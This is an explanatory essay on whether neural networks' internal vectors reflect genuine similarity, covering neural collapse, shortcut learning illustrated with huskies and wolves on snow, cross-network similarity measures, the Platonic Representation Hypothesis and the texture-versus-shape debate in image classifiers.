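# Do neural networks capture genuine similarity, and at what level of abstraction?

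## What it means for a network to treat two cases as alike

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or the next word. Along the way, it computes a list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation or embedding. Researchers commonly count two inputs as alike when their vectors are close together, but they disagree about what that closeness means. Two photographs may have nearby vectors because both show huskies or because both happen to show snow, and researchers can't tell which from the distance alone.

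### From input to vector

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, split an image classifier into two parts. All the layers but the last compute a vector, h(x), from the image x. The last layer has a weight vector and a constant for each class. It scores each class by taking the inner product of h(x) and the weight vector (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) and adding the constant, then outputs the class with the highest score. The last layer receives only h(x), so two images with the same vector get the same label, however different they look.

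*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input. This definition doesn't require a classifier, so it also covers language models and networks that learn from images without labels. The vectors are usually long. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) took between 1024 and 4096 numbers per image from four well-known classifiers. Each layer produces its own vector, so a claim about which inputs a network treats as similar has to name the layer.

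Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. A program runs labelled examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that rises as the outputs differ more from the correct labels), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The labels don't specify distances between images, so those distances are a by-product of getting the labels right.

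Training a network to classify images can also arrange its internal vectors in a very regular pattern, called neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 classifiers, across three network designs and seven image collections, and continued training after the networks made almost no errors on the training images. The vectors of images in the same class moved towards their class average, and the class averages spread out until every pair was at nearly the same angle. The networks also came closer to giving each image the label of the nearest class average. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) shows that, for two designs in current use and under certain assumptions about the training data, this arrangement is the best one the training objective allows. It is probably not the best when some classes have far more examples than others.

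### From vectors to likeness

To turn two vectors into a score, researchers commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the inner product and |a| is the length of a. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A case's k nearest neighbours are the k other cases with the highest scores.

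These two ideas are enough to make a classifier. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a study of networks that learn from images without labels, labels each test image from the ten nearest images in the full ImageNet training set, a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1000 categories. The network gets no further training, so the accuracy depends on which images it already places near one another.

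A toy network might represent each photograph with two coordinates, one for species (1 for a husky, −1 for a wolf) and one for background (2 for snow, −2 for grass). A husky on snow is then (1, 2), a wolf on snow is (−1, 2), and a husky on grass is (1, −2). Each vector has length √5, so the cosine similarity is (1 × −1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 0.6 between the two photographs on snow and (1 × 1 + 2 × −2) / 5 = −0.6 between the two huskies. The network therefore groups the photographs by background, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with only the other two photographs as labelled examples would call the husky on snow a wolf.

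A probe (a small classifier trained to read one property from a representation) would still recover the species from the first coordinate without error. Background outweighs species in the cosine because its values are larger, so scaling up the species coordinate enough would reverse the grouping.

Trained networks do show imbalances of this kind. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes experiments in which networks were trained to compute several features of the same input. Even after a network had learned all of them, its vectors reflected some substantially more than others, depending on how complex a feature was, how early the network learned it and how common it was in the data. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that simpler features, which networks tend to learn first, usually make up more of the representation.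 Training on the harder feature first narrowed the gap.

The husky and wolf example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions. The experimenters hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an existing network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the image. They built this bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice the fault, so it isn't evidence of how often networks go wrong without such a setup. The results do suggest that the fault is easy to miss: of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue after seeing ten predictions, and 25 did after also seeing an explanation of each one.

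### Uniting and incidental features

Any two things are alike in some way, so a judgement of likeness needs a respect, meaning the property or properties on which someone compares them. The two huskies match in species, and the husky and the wolf on snow match in background.

Which respect matters depends on what someone wants to predict. Say it is whether the animal will come when called. Species goes on predicting that wherever the animal stands, which makes it a uniting feature, a shared feature that still predicts the properties of interest when circumstances change. Snow predicts it too, as long as all the photographs come from a place where the wolves keep to the snow and the huskies to the lawn. Move a husky onto the snow and the prediction fails. Snow is an incidental feature here: the cases share it in the data at hand, and it stops predicting once circumstances change. A decision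 rule that relies on it ("snow, therefore wolf") is a shortcut, which works on data like the training data and fails when background and label come apart. (For someone who wants to know how cold it was when the camera went off, snow would be the uniting feature.)

The definitions suggest changing the circumstances to test what still predicts. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) does this with CounterAnimal, a collection of unedited photographs of animals against usual backgrounds and unusual ones, such as grass for polar bears (*SwordBench*, 2026). In training, each of two similar-looking animals appears on only one background, for instance one on snow and the other on grass. The test swaps the backgrounds, and a classifier that has learned the background fails badly.

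Networks that were not deliberately made to fail can also lose accuracy when the background changes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, classified waterbirds correctly 88.3% of the time against water and 70.1% against land. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that the CounterAnimal dataset sorts its images into easy and hard ones by CLIP's own accuracy. It adds that a fall in accuracy need not mean that a model relies on the background, and that high accuracy does not prove that it relies on the animal. This objection applies less to the waterbird figures, since they come from the same birds against different backgrounds.

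Neural collapse does not show which kind of feature a network relies on. If every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow and every husky on grass, the vectors can gather at their class averages whether the network relies on the animal or the background, and the training loss can be equally low. The difference appears only when the network is given a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as a husky on snow.

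### Levels of abstraction

Whether two cases are alike also depends on the level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a way of grouping cases, and coarser levels ignore more of the differences between them. Groupings can nest, as when photographs of one husky fall within photographs of huskies, which fall within photographs of dogs, which fall within photographs of animals. Photographs of two different huskies are in separate groups at the finest level but in the same group at the next. Photographs of a husky and a wolf are in the same group only at the level of animals.

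Choosing the wrong level of abstraction is a different mistake from choosing the wrong respect in which to compare cases. The category "photographs taken in snow" includes some huskies and some wolves but not others, so sorting animals into broader or narrower kinds will never produce it.

Training labels push a classifier towards one level of abstraction, that of the labels themselves. If a network collapsed completely on the label "dog", its last layer before the output would represent huskies and poodles as a single point. Complete collapse would also erase similarities between classes. Because the class averages settle at equal angles to one another, a classifier with separate classes for huskies, wolves and lorries would place huskies no closer to wolves than to lorries. Trained networks approach these limits without necessarily reaching them, but the limits show that a good classifier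 can represent similarity poorly.

### Likeness in one network, agreement between two

The discussion so far concerns similarity within a network, meaning how close two inputs lie in its representation. Much of the published evidence instead concerns similarity between networks, meaning how far they agree on which inputs are alike. Two networks can agree perfectly and both be wrong, as when both group inputs by snow and so misplace the husky.

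Comparing the vectors directly rarely works, because one network's coordinates need not correspond to another's and the vectors may have different numbers of coordinates. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, instead feeds the same inputs to both systems, records the similarity (or dissimilarity) of every pair of inputs in a table for each system, and correlates the two tables. *Representational geometry*, which explains the method for brain research, notes that this avoids having to match individual neurons to units in a model. People can take the place of one of the networks. Peterson and his co-authors used six sets of 120 photographs, collected ten human similarity ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set, and correlated the average ratings with the inner products of the networks' vectors. The best network gave a reasonable first approximation of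 the human table.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure that Huh and his co-authors chose for their experiments, uses less of the table. For each input, it counts the inputs that are among the k nearest neighbours in both networks and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs, from 0 (no neighbours in common) to 1 (identical neighbours). *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the score depends on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far away they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), includes a similar measure that divides instead by the number of inputs that are among the neighbours in either network, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

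Suppose a second toy network grouped the same three photographs by species:

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow, wolf on snow | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Husky on snow, husky on grass | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | −1 | −1 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.04, so by RSA the networks have almost nothing in common. Mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1 gives a score of two thirds. The husky on snow has a different nearest neighbour in each network, but it is the nearest neighbour of the other two photographs in both networks, because the one remaining candidate is further away. With so few candidates, two networks can easily agree, and the measure has other faults.

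Two networks can also agree on broad categories but disagree about which members of a category are most alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a captioned photograph of a car. Given many candidates, a vision network may match it to a car in the same pose, while a language network, using the captions, matches it to the same model of car in any pose.

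### Why the grouping matters

A network's response to a new case depends on which training cases it treats as similar. This is true by construction for a nearest-neighbour classifier. It is nearly true for a classifier that has undergone neural collapse, which compares the new case with class averages instead of individual cases.

A more general argument comes from kernel machines, an older family of methods. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that a kernel machine computes the similarity of a new input to every training example and uses those similarities to weight the examples' known answers. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) claims that any model trained by gradient descent, the stepwise lowering of the loss described above, approximates such a machine. The similarity in that theorem measures how alike two inputs are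 for the model along the path its parameters took during training, which is different from the cosine between their representations. The theorem therefore supports the general point that training examples influence how a model treats new inputs, but it leaves open whether the examples with the nearest vectors are the ones that have this influence.

There are three main positions on what it means when a network gives two cases nearby vectors. Huh and his co-authors argue that networks recover real structure, because as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produces the data. Others hold that networks keep whatever helps them predict, so a feature that lowers the training loss enters the representation whether it is incidental or makes the cases genuinely alike. The third position is that two cases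 are alike or unlike only in a chosen respect, and that a network's vectors reflect one of many possible weightings of their features.

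## The view that networks recover real structure

Huh and colleagues call their position the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of a cave in which people see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events that produce them correspond to the real things. A photograph of a husky and the caption "a husky in the snow" come from the same event, so a network trained on photographs and a network trained on text both have indirect access to it. As the two networks improve, they should measure the distance between events in increasingly similar ways, because each approximates the probabilities of events.

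### How a network discards irrelevant variation

Compared pixel by pixel, an image of a cat from the front can be closer to an image of a dog from the front than to one of the same cat from behind. A network that groups the two images of the cat has to ignore the pose. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Buckner explains how layered networks do this, a process he calls transformational abstraction. His account concerns nuisance variables, such as size, position and angle of view, which change the pixels without changing the category.

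The networks he discusses are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. A filter produces a high number where its feature appears, such as a vertical edge, and a threshold sets low numbers to zero. A pooling step then summarises neighbouring results, often by keeping only the largest, so the output barely changes if the edge moves by a pixel or two. The next layer applies its own filters to these summaries to detect combinations of edges, and later layers detect combinations of those. Views of one category that began far apart end up close together.

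Buckner applies this to a puzzle about abstract ideas. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley mocked him for describing a picture with contradictory properties. Buckner treats the general idea as a region in the space of vectors, where triangles of every shape lie closer to one another than to squares. This region can contain both equilateral and scalene triangles without contradiction.

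The account shows how a network can place images close together because they show the same kind of thing, even when they look different. It works best for variation that affects nearly every category in the same way, such as small shifts in position, which pooling handles by design. Background is harder to handle because the filters have no built-in way to mark snow, for example, as irrelevant. A network has to learn that from photographs of the same animals on different ground.

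### Three reasons to expect agreement

Networks may be able to discard irrelevant variation in many ways, so two networks could do it differently. Huh and his co-authors propose three reasons why fewer of these ways remain as networks improve.

The multitask scaling hypothesis is that each additional task or training example rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell huskies from lorries can rely on fur, ears or wheels. If it also has to tell huskies from wolves, judge whether an animal is running and find it in a cluttered scene, fewer representations will work for all of these tasks.

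According to the capacity hypothesis, two large networks are more likely than two small ones to learn similar representations. If a training objective has a best representation, small networks may be unable to compute it and may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to it.

Size also creates a problem, because a network with a billion parameters can fit the same data in many complicated ways. The simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to address this. Trained networks tend towards simple fits even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

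All three are reasons to expect agreement, but only the pressure from many tasks gives much reason to expect it on uniting features. A feature that helps with many unrelated tasks is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. A bias towards simplicity, by contrast, would favour snow over the wolf's anatomy whenever snow is easier to detect and is enough to identify wolves in the training photographs. Huh and his co-authors accept that a system built for one narrow task may do well with shortcuts, and they restrict their argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks.

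### The original evidence

Their vision experiments compared 78 models on 1000 photographs of places. The measure, mutual nearest neighbours, was how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. They also tested how well each model transferred to a varied set of visual tasks. The models that solved more of these tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more.

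The experiments on vision and language used Wikipedia images and their captions. The researchers gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then compared the two models' neighbours. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, which had trained on images paired with text, agreed more with the language models than the other vision models did, but its agreement fell after further training on ImageNet labels.

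The scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the two models share about one neighbour in six. This is still well above chance, since two models that each picked ten neighbours at random from 1000 images would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models. Some of the gap seems to come from what captions leave out, because the score rose when the researchers used longer, more detailed captions.

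The result also depends on the measure. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares all the pairwise similarities of two networks at once, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason to compare nearest neighbours instead, but it limits the claim to agreement about which cases are closest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a similarly narrow conclusion after recalibrating the scores.

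### Why co-occurrence could give every network the same distances

To say what networks might be converging on, Huh and colleagues turn to mathematics. Their derivation covers contrastive learners, networks that train by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It relies on a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

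P(a, b) is the probability that two observations made close together are a and b. P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each observation overall. PMI is zero if a and b occur together as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

Suppose the three photographs from the earlier example (a husky on snow, a wolf on snow and a husky on grass) are frames in a long recording by someone who follows one animal at a time. In 900 pairs of successive frames, each photograph comes first in a third of the pairs and second in a third. By chance, any one photograph would follow any other 900 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 100 times. The husky often walks from the snow to the grass and back, so the husky on grass follows the husky on snow 120 times, and vice versa. The PMI of the two husky photographs is log(120/100) = 0.18, using natural logarithms. The wolf on snow follows the husky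 on snow only 30 times, so the PMI of those two photographs is log(30/100) = −1.20.

A contrastive learner receives a pair and has to estimate the odds that it is positive (from frames close together) and not negative (drawn at random). Bayes' rule gives the correct answer:

log [ P(positive | a, b) / P(negative | a, b) ] = PMI(a, b) + log [ P(positive) / P(negative) ]

The last term is the same for every pair. The network computes its estimate from the inner product of the two vectors, f(a) · f(b), so training pushes that inner product towards PMI plus a constant. Under a mild condition on how smooth the world is, some set of vectors makes the inner product equal that target exactly. In the example, these vectors would give the two huskies a larger inner product than the husky and the wolf on snow.

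The derivation then assumes an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. In that world, images occur together with the same probabilities as the events behind them, and so do descriptions. A network trained only on images and one trained only on text would therefore learn the same inner products, up to a constant.

A study of colour gives the idea some support outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours appear together in small photographs, and others from language models trained on text. The arrangements were roughly alike, and close to how people perceive differences between colours.

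Real observations do not meet the condition that each event has one image and one description. A caption omits most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and his co-authors suggest that agreement is therefore limited by how much information images and text share.

### Accidents of collection

The derivation takes the recording as given, but what gets recorded depends on where someone chose to point the camera. Suppose the same animals are recorded again by two fixed cameras, one in a snowfield and one on a lawn. Huskies and wolves now appear one after another in the snowfield footage, while successive frames from the lawn mostly show the same husky.

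| Pair | Following an animal: count in each order | PMI | Fixed cameras: count in each order | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow, wolf on snow | 30 | −1.20 | 120 | 0.18 |
| Husky on snow, husky on grass | 120 | 0.18 | 30 | −1.20 |
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 30 | −1.20 | 30 | −1.20 |

A network that learned the first recording perfectly would group the two huskies together, while one that learned the second perfectly would group the two animals on snow. Both would have recovered the statistics of their data. Huh and colleagues define the reality that networks model as the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. The camera's position helps determine which events those are, even though it is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether the animal will come when called.

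More varied data help somewhat. Combining equal parts of the two recordings gives both pairs a count of 75 and a PMI of −0.29, so the network no longer favours the background but does not favour the species either. To favour the species, it would need data showing huskies on sand, on carpet and in cars, so that huskies keep occurring with huskies while the backgrounds change. More data cannot remove an accidental correlation that every collection shares. If people everywhere photograph wolves in the wild and huskies near houses, networks trained on different collections will agree partly because of photographers' habits.

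### Dimensions that many networks share

Two networks could agree because of a few properties they both represent, even if the rest of their vectors differ. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for such properties in more than 200,000 dimensions of vision networks. Each dimension was a principal component, one of the perpendicular directions along which a network's responses to images vary. They tried to predict each dimension's values from the responses of other networks, one network at a time, and used the median correlation between predicted and actual values as the dimension's universality score. A score near 1 means that at least half of the other networks carry nearly the same information.

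Most dimensions scored near 0, but a small group scored high whether the networks differed in their random starting values, their architecture or their training task. Brain scans of eight people looking at the same photographs predicted these dimensions best. Across the three sets of trained networks, the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain ranged from 0.61 to 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after the researchers controlled for the fact that high-variance components tend to score well on both.

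Untrained networks with random parameters also had universal dimensions, which come from regularities in the images, so learning does not explain all the sharing. The universal dimensions of untrained networks resembled brain activity much less than those of trained networks did. The evidence for learned structure therefore rests on both the match with the brain and the agreement between networks.

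Discussing this work in *When neural network representations converge*, van Bree (2024) asks whether convergence might only reflect which features tend to occur together in the training data. He replies that brains do not train on collections such as ImageNet, so a match between networks and brains may reflect demands that any system faces in solving the same task. This is a good reason to doubt that the quirks of any one dataset explain the match, but a weaker reason to doubt that the match comes from a bias in what people choose to photograph and label, because human interests shape both the pictures and the tasks.

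The brain evidence for language models is less settled. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and judged that they broadly supported the hypothesis, and that larger models usually predicted brain activity better. But when one of the studies, by Lin and co-authors, compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length, the apparent benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. This suggests that some of the benefit came from longer vectors.

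Chen and Bonner's method shows that networks share dimensions but reveals less about what those dimensions contain. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined their content in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 models and 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's table of pairwise similarities into 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. For 1,059 of the dimensions, people then described what the highest-ranking photographs had in common.

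They found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by kind of object or by concept, sometimes along with visual appearance. This is the best evidence here that networks share more than colour and texture.

The same study found that removing a universal dimension from a model's similarity table distorted the table about as much as removing a dimension specific to that model. Shared, meaningful dimensions therefore have no special weight in determining which photographs a model treats as alike, and the vectors for two photographs may be close because of something that no other model represents.

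Mahner and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's average universality and its size or ImageNet accuracy. This counts against the idea that scale and competence drive convergence, but it does not directly contradict the results of Huh and colleagues, who measured similarity by close neighbours and competence across many tasks. Narrow training did seem to matter, since models trained on separate tasks from a visual benchmark had low universality. Among these, the models trained to classify objects had the most universal dimensions, and those trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. As Mahner and colleagues point out, most of the 162 models come from work on tasks that people find useful, so a wider range of systems might share less.

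### Translating between networks without examples

Text-embedding models turn passages into vectors for search and comparison, and two models may give the same passage unrelated coordinates. A translator between them normally learns from passages that both models have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built vec2vec, a translator that learns without any such passages.

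The task resembles matching two unlabelled maps of the same country. If the towns form a distinctive pattern, the distances between them are enough to work out which town is which. vec2vec maps the vectors of both models into a common space, and from there into either model's own space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify. The translator is also trained to preserve the inner products between vectors and to bring a vector close to its starting point when it is translated into the other model's space and back.

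The researchers trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short passages, drawn from questions and Wikipedia-sourced answers. They tested it on new passages in batches of 8192. Vectors translated from IBM's Granite model to GTR, which is built on a different base network, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the correct ones. The correct vector was the nearest of the 8192 in 99% of cases. Without translation, the average similarity was −0.03 and the correct vector ranked about as high as it would by chance.

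Such a result would be very unlikely if the two models arranged passages in unrelated ways. It shows more than a raised similarity score would, because the arrangement alone can identify individual passages. Jha and his co-authors call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it covers only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, and in that respect it is narrower than the original hypothesis.

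The translations were much worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, translators between models with different base networks found the correct vector 1% to 60% of the time. Between CLIP and the text-only models, the figure ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. The results support the idea that models share a common geometry for ordinary English text. That geometry could come from the world the text describes or from how people write about it.

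### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that convergence, even if perfect, cannot establish what a representation is about. They draw on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with the horse as an error, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Listing the state's causes does not settle which of these it represents.

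The same difficulty arises if every wolf in a network's training photographs stands on snow and one coordinate is high for all of those photographs. The coordinate could stand for wolves, for snow or for wolves on snow. If a second network has a matching coordinate, the match is consistent with all three descriptions.

Teleosemantics, one family of answers to Fodor, ties what a state represents to its function. In the classical version, that function comes from evolution, which would leave out artificial networks. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and feedback. On his view, one would have to find out what the rest of the network does with the coordinate and how that contributes to success or failure at a task, and comparing tables of similarities doesn't reveal either.

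They also describe a more modest reading that the objection does not rule out: different models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading does not specify what that structure is. It is also close to what the mathematics of Huh and colleagues supports, since their derivation concerns probabilities of co-occurrence and does not depend on a theory of meaning. The objection is a bigger problem for the comparison with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories are getting closer to the truth.

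The modest reading is often enough for deciding whether two cases are genuinely alike. A doctor comparing two patients' slides needs to know whether a coordinate will still predict the disease in slides from another hospital, not what it represents in Fodor's sense. Convergence on a statistical model of the available slides does not guarantee that the prediction will hold there.

### Shared attributes with different weights

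Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a more specific account of what networks share. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network's vector for an input is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute the input has. Their model is:

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input X has, and only a few entries are ones. M(X) gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions the network uses to represent the attributes. Z depends only on the input, so it is the same for every network, while M, A and the noise depend on the network and its training.

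If the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the inner product of two inputs' vectors is roughly what you get by multiplying the two strengths of each attribute they share and adding the results. Inputs that share many attributes are then close in every good network. Relations between more distant inputs can still differ from one network to another, which would explain why networks agree more on close neighbours than on overall geometry.

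To test the account, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Agreement between vision and language networks was often higher for the rewritten vectors than for the originals. Subtracting each network's average vector also consistently raised agreement. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models was higher for common words than for rare ones. The pattern was consistent with an error that halves when a word is four times as frequent. This fits the finding that medical records translate poorly, since many of their terms are rare in ordinary text.

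This account helps explain the agreement, but its attributes include backgrounds such as "on snow" as well as species such as "husky". A husky on snow shares one attribute with a wolf on snow and another with a husky on grass. If the attributes have equal strengths and the vectors have length 1, Bangachev and colleagues' model gives both pairs an inner product of 0.5. If a network instead gives species a strength of 0.9 and background a strength of 0.44, the inner product is 0.81 for the two huskies and 0.19 for the two animals on snow. Swapping the strengths reverses the result. The strengths depend on the training data and the objective, so two networks can represent the same real attributes but differ in which animal they place closer to the husky on snow.

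## The view that networks keep whatever predicts

Bangachev and colleagues' model does not explain what makes one attribute stronger than another. According to the view that networks keep whatever predicts, an attribute becomes strong because it helps a network get its training answers right, whether or not it makes the cases genuinely similar.

### What the training loss measures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this view a simple mathematical form. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is the average, over the data, of the label times the feature:

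usefulness of f = E[ y · f(x) ]

Let wolves be +1 and huskies −1, with equal numbers of each. A snow feature is +1 if the photograph shows snow and −1 if it doesn't. If 95 of every 100 photographs show either a wolf with snow or a husky without it, the usefulness of snow is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A muzzle feature that identifies the species correctly in 90 of every 100 photographs has a usefulness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. In the simplest version of their model, the loss falls in proportion to usefulness, so a unit of weight on snow lowers it more than a unit on the muzzle.

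Now suppose the network has to classify photographs from a park where each animal stands on snow half the time. The usefulness of snow drops to 0, while the usefulness of the muzzle stays at 0.80. The training loss does not reflect this change, because it is an average over the training photographs.

Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, adds to the problem. It equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and the size of its gradient with respect to that label's score is proportional to 1 − p. Once snow alone has raised p to 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5, so training does little to make the network learn the muzzle as well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

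### Why ordinary test sets miss shortcuts

Researchers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. This can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the test photographs come from the same source and contain the same accidental patterns. In the earlier example, the snow rule would even score higher on the test (95%) than the muzzle rule (90%).

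Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned location. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, location or size all fitted the training pictures, so only pictures that broke one of these patterns could show which rule the network had learned.

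They recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data but still have a clear right answer. They list many failures that such tests exposed, including classifiers that missed cows on beaches and a pneumonia detector that relied partly on identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. They also warn that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts.

This is a strong argument against inferring from test accuracy that a network groups cases by uniting features, but it doesn't show that networks always take shortcuts. A convolutional network could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons, because its design makes location hard to use. Geirhos and his co-authors call such tendencies inductive biases and trace them to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of optimisation. Two features that predict equally well may give the same loss, but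 the training process as a whole usually favours one of them.

### Texture against shape

For several years, the best-known evidence about what image classifiers use came from pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these with style transfer, a technique that keeps the outlines of one image and gives it the surface patterns of another. They asked people and four convolutional networks to sort the pictures into 16 categories. The usual score for this test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets it out, is:

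shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that match the shape, and n_t is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither are not counted. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%.

The researchers suspected that the networks ignored overall shape because ImageNet didn't require it. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers therefore gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on these pictures, its top-five score was 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, because the same design now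 learned to use shape, which still predicted the label.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original reading. They point out that the "texture" in the mixed pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered more area than the shape because it filled the background as well as the object. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test measures which cue determines the answer when two conflict, and a network may depend on different cues in ordinary photographs. A network may also encode shape in its middle layers even if texture determines its answer.

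Burgert and his co-authors instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each of 800 photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shape of parts as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table shows the share of original accuracy that 20 people and three of the networks kept.

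| | Overall shape disrupted | Shape of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the comparison between columns is not quite fair. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape, so some of the larger drop may come from shuffling being the stronger treatment. They acknowledge that neither method removes its target completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they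 show that the basic ResNet-50 loses much more than people do when only small pieces remain intact.

Their results on other kinds of images fit the view that networks keep whatever predicts. Networks of the same design usually depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Fields and residential areas have characteristic textures, so it makes sense to learn them.

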